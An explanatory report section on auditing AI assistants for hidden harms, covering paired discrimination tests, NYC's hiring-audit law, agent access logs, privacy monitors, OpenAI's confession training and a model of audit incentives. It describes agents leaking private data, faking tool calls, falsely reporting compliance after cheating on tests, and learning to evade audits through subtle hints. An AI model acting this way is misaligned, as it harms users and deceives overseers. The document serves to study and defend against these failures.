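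Researchers can also avoid private data by studying public posts. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to filter 5.7 million Reddit posts and found about 575,000 that seemed to describe harms from AI. Posts about AI agents breaching privacy or security became more common over the 18 months they studied.

They checked the filter on 50 posts it had flagged and 50 it hadn't. About 30% of the flagged posts were not about AI harms, and the filter had caught 97% of the relevant posts in the sample. The 97% figure rests on a single missed post among the 50 unflagged ones, and it is probably too high for the full collection, where unflagged posts outnumber flagged ones by about nine to one. At the same rate of misses, the filter would have caught only about 80% of the relevant posts there. This method can find only harms that somebody noticed and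 wrote about.

### Two job seekers who differ only in age

A paired test needs neither a complaint nor anyone's private data, because the testers invent the people. To test for case C, they could create 400 pairs of job seekers. Both people in a pair have the same CV, the same history with the assistant and the same request, but one is 35 and the other is 58. The testers post a suitable vacancy on a job site, so they know it exists, and check whether it appears on each shortlist. Suppose they get these results:

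| | Older user sees the vacancy | Older user doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Younger user sees the vacancy | 300 pairs | 42 pairs |
| Younger user doesn't | 18 pairs | 40 pairs |

The assistant listed the vacancy for 85.5% of the younger users and 79.5% of the older ones. Some pairs would differ by chance because an assistant's answers vary from one run to the next, but those differences should favor each age equally often. If age made no difference, the pairs that differed would split at least as unevenly as 42 to 18 only about three times in 1,000. The test is good evidence of unequal treatment that no older user could have detected from her own list.

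Because the testers post the vacancy themselves, they can also see that 14.5% of younger users missed it. If an assistant left a job off everyone's list, a comparison between ages would not reveal the omission.

In a 2019 study, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues used a similar method on job advertising, buying Facebook ads for different jobs and choosing the same target audience for all of them. Facebook showed the ads for lumber jobs to an audience that was 90% male and the ads for supermarket cashier jobs to one that was 85% female. The advertisers' settings can't explain this gap, but differences in men's and women's interest or qualifications might.

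Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) therefore compared ads for jobs with similar requirements at companies whose existing workforces differed, such as delivery drivers for Domino's and for Instacart. They found that Facebook still skewed the audience by gender in a way that qualifications couldn't explain, but they found no such skew on LinkedIn. The researchers in both studies didn't need anyone to report a missing ad, though they couldn't tell which ads a particular woman had missed.

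Testing an assistant is harder if it adapts to its user. Many audits change the name in a prompt and send it to a model with no memory of earlier conversations. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that such audits miss harms that develop as a system adapts to a user. The job seekers in the example have invented histories, which may differ from the months of messages a real user accumulates. Cha warns that closer personalization could require extra work from minority users and reduce their privacy, and wants users and their communities to help define harm as they use a system. Their involvement would help with harms people can recognize, which are Cha's concern, but not with a job vacancy that the assistant leaves out.

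Simulated users also let a judge look for harm without waiting for a user to react. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) generated 48,540 conversations between ten models and simulated teenagers and adults, using matched scenarios. The models avoided the harmful behavior under test in 53.1% of evaluations. The scenarios put pressure on the models, so this isn't the rate in everyday use. The AI judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

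### New York's bias audits

A government can require audits instead of leaving them to volunteers. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission a yearly bias audit and publish the results. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first law in the world to require this for commercial products.

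As AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* explains, the auditor calculates how often the tool selects people from each group, then compares the groups:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest group's selection rate

A ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. In the invented test above, the ratio for older users would be 79.5 / 85.5, or 0.93, which is above that threshold even though the paired test gave clear evidence of a difference. The law also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it would not require anyone to calculate a ratio for age. And an audit of applicants can't count people who never applied because they never saw the vacancy.

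Few employers appear to publish audit reports or the notices that the law requires for applicants. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Employers have much freedom to decide whether the law covers their software, so a missing report doesn't prove a violation.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reviewed how New York City enforces Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17. The city had received only two complaints in two years. When the auditors made 12 test calls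 to its complaint line, staff sent only three to the right place.

Two complaints are very weak evidence that hardly anyone was harmed. Applicants often don't know that AI screened them, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Enforcing an audit law through complaints therefore has much the same weakness as training on thumbs-down ratings. The city has agreed to do more of its own checks, and New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

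### Records of what the assistant opened

Hospitals face something like case A with human staff, since a patient doesn't notice when an employee looks at her file out of curiosity. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, studied a large medical center that monitors access to patients' records. In seven months, its system flagged 444 employees who had, without permission, opened the file of a patient they weren't treating. Of these, 219 got an email the same night telling them that the hospital had noticed. Only 4 of them did it again, compared with 90 of the 225 who got no email.

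The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial ended, so a warning seems to have been enough. One author works for Protenus, which sells this kind of monitoring, but the gap between 2% and 40% is very large.

The hospital knew who was treating whom, but a developer who wants to use a log of opened folders in the same way must first decide which folders a task requires. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) specifies in advance the least information needed for each of 1,182 test tasks. In one task, a user asks for a scholarship report saved as a Word document, and a spreadsheet with the same name also contains details of psychiatric treatment. The ten AI agents tested took in personal data that the task didn't need in 7% to 52% of cases.

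Agents that completed more tasks also tended to take in more unnecessary data. An instruction to respect privacy reduced this, but by less than half for every agent that received it. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may behave differently.

An audit that reads only an agent's final output can miss most privacy violations. In *AgentSCOPE*, Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues (2026) found violations in the output in 24% to 40% of scenarios, depending on the model, but in 82% to 94% when they examined every step. They used only 62 scenarios, all about one fictional user. Some violations weren't the agent's fault, such as when the user revealed too much in her request or an email search returned more than the task needed. The count also depends on the detection method. For GPT-4.1, an AI judge found violations in 92% of scenarios and a keyword search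 found them in 61%.

Developers can also use these records to stop a leak before it happens. In *AgentPrivArena*, Wang and Zhang (2026) had a second model list the private facts an agent came across and check every message before the agent sent it. The second model could approve the message, make it vaguer or block it. Leaks fell from 46.8% of tasks to 17.8%, and the agents remained about as helpful. Simply telling the agents to respect privacy reduced leaks only to 43.0%. AI judges decided what counted as a leak, and people had not yet checked their decisions.

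This would probably help in case B, but it would do little in case A. With the second model monitoring them, the agents still came across 74.2% of the private facts, compared with 79.2% without it. The second model also failed to list 29.5% of the facts the agents had read, and it couldn't protect facts it hadn't listed.

A record can also help the user herself. The system in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) logs each private item it sends out, with the recipient and the time. After losing her interview, the woman in case B could use such a log to look up what her assistant had told the hiring manager, though she would still need a reason to look. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends giving users a way to inspect what an agent did for them.

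These uses assume that the log is complete and accurate. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) recommends comparing it with an independent record that no action can bypass. For email, this could be the mail server's own log. The precaution seems justified, because *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) cites an investigation in which about 7% of transcripts contained faked tool calls.

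*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log is also a privacy risk, since it may contain personal data the agent retrieved. A developer could reduce that risk in case A by recording only folder names and times, although a folder name like "Therapist" would still reveal personal information.

### Models that confess

OpenAI has tried training a model to report its own violations. In *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a request and then writes a separate confession, which covers the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed them, and any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it broke a rule.

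In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. That would be about 9% of its violations if it broke its instructions in half of the cases, and 22% if it broke them in a fifth. OpenAI reports that most of the failures to confess came from genuine confusion.

The reward model still has to judge whether a confession is true, the usual difficulty with asking an assistant what it knows. OpenAI trained without labels for which answers broke the rules, assuming that a model finds it easier to support the truth with evidence than to invent a convincing story. In one experiment, the same weak judge scored both answers and confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, but its confessions became more honest. This is encouraging, though OpenAI describes the work as a small proof of concept.

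Without such training, self-reports are much less reliable. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found at least one false or misleading claim in 37% of 435 reports. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), Gemma 4 26B broke a rule and then reported that it had complied in 12 of 20 cases, while Qwen 3.8 27B did so in none of 10. Agents may also be least likely to report problems when developers most need to know about them. In coding tasks whose tests conflicted with the instructions, *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that about 83% of the agents that didn't cheat mentioned the conflict in their reports, compared with about 51% of those that cheated.

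Models can also confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B about four traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations. Llama falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5% of theirs.

Penalizing a model for the violations it confesses would give it an incentive to stop confessing. OpenAI therefore presents confessions as a way to find misbehavior, not to prevent it. To discourage misbehavior, developers need other evidence on which to base penalties.

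### How much auditing changes the incentive

Suppose a hidden wrong adds b to an answer's rating. The user notices it with probability p, and the assistant then loses L. On average, the wrong pays if b is greater than pL. Now suppose the developer audits a randomly chosen share q of all episodes, detects a fraction d of the wrongs in them, and applies the same penalty. The chance that someone catches the assistant rises to

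p + (1 − p) · q · d

The wrong stops paying when this chance reaches b/L, so the developer must audit at least

q = (b/L − p) / ((1 − p) · d)

Suppose a leak like the one in case B adds 0.2 to a reply's rating, carries a penalty of 2 if anyone catches it, and has a 2% chance of being noticed by the user. Without audits, the expected penalty is 0.04, so the gain outweighs it. To raise the expected penalty to 0.2, the total chance of detection must reach 10%. If audits detect 60% of leaks, the developer must audit about 14% of episodes (0.08 / 0.588).

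False alarms raise that share. If an audit wrongly penalizes a fraction f of harmless episodes, behaving well also has a cost, and the gap between behaving well and badly shrinks. The required share becomes

q = (b/L − p) / ((1 − p) · d − f)

| What changes | Share of episodes to audit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14% |
| Audits detect 30% of leaks instead of 60% | 27% |
| The penalty is 4 instead of 2 | 5% |
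| Audits wrongly penalize 10% of harmless episodes | 16% |
| Audits wrongly penalize 30% of harmless episodes | 28% |

False alarms also discourage useful behavior. With a 10% false alarm rate, harmless episodes receive an average penalty of about 0.03. If the false alarms mostly occur when an assistant opens a private folder for a good reason, the average penalty for opening one with good reason will be higher, and the assistant may learn to avoid these folders even when a task requires them. As with the email reviewers, most penalties will be mistakes when leaks are rare.

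Auditing more episodes can't make up for audits that check for the wrong things. In this example, if audits detect less than about 8% of leaks, leaking still earns more reward on average than not leaking, even when the developer audits every episode.

An average detection rate can hide the same problem. Suppose two-thirds of leaks mention a secret outright, and audits catch 90% of these. The other third only hint at it, and audits catch none. The overall detection rate is 60%, so the developer audits 14% of episodes as before. The average penalty for an outright leak is now 0.28, which is more than it gains. A hint still gains 0.2 and has an average penalty of only 0.04, so training continues to favor it. Once outright leaks disappear, the audits find almost nothing, and the developer may conclude that the assistant has stopped leaking.

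Penalizing only the harms that audits detect can move the blind spot from the user to the auditor. In Wang and Zhang's tests, the second model's list left out some private facts, and an assistant could learn to exploit gaps of this kind. To check for this, a developer can plant many kinds of violations and measure how often audits detect each one. The developer can also keep a different, more thorough audit out of training and use it only to measure the remaining harms, because an assistant that never trains on an audit's results has less chance to learn what that audit misses.
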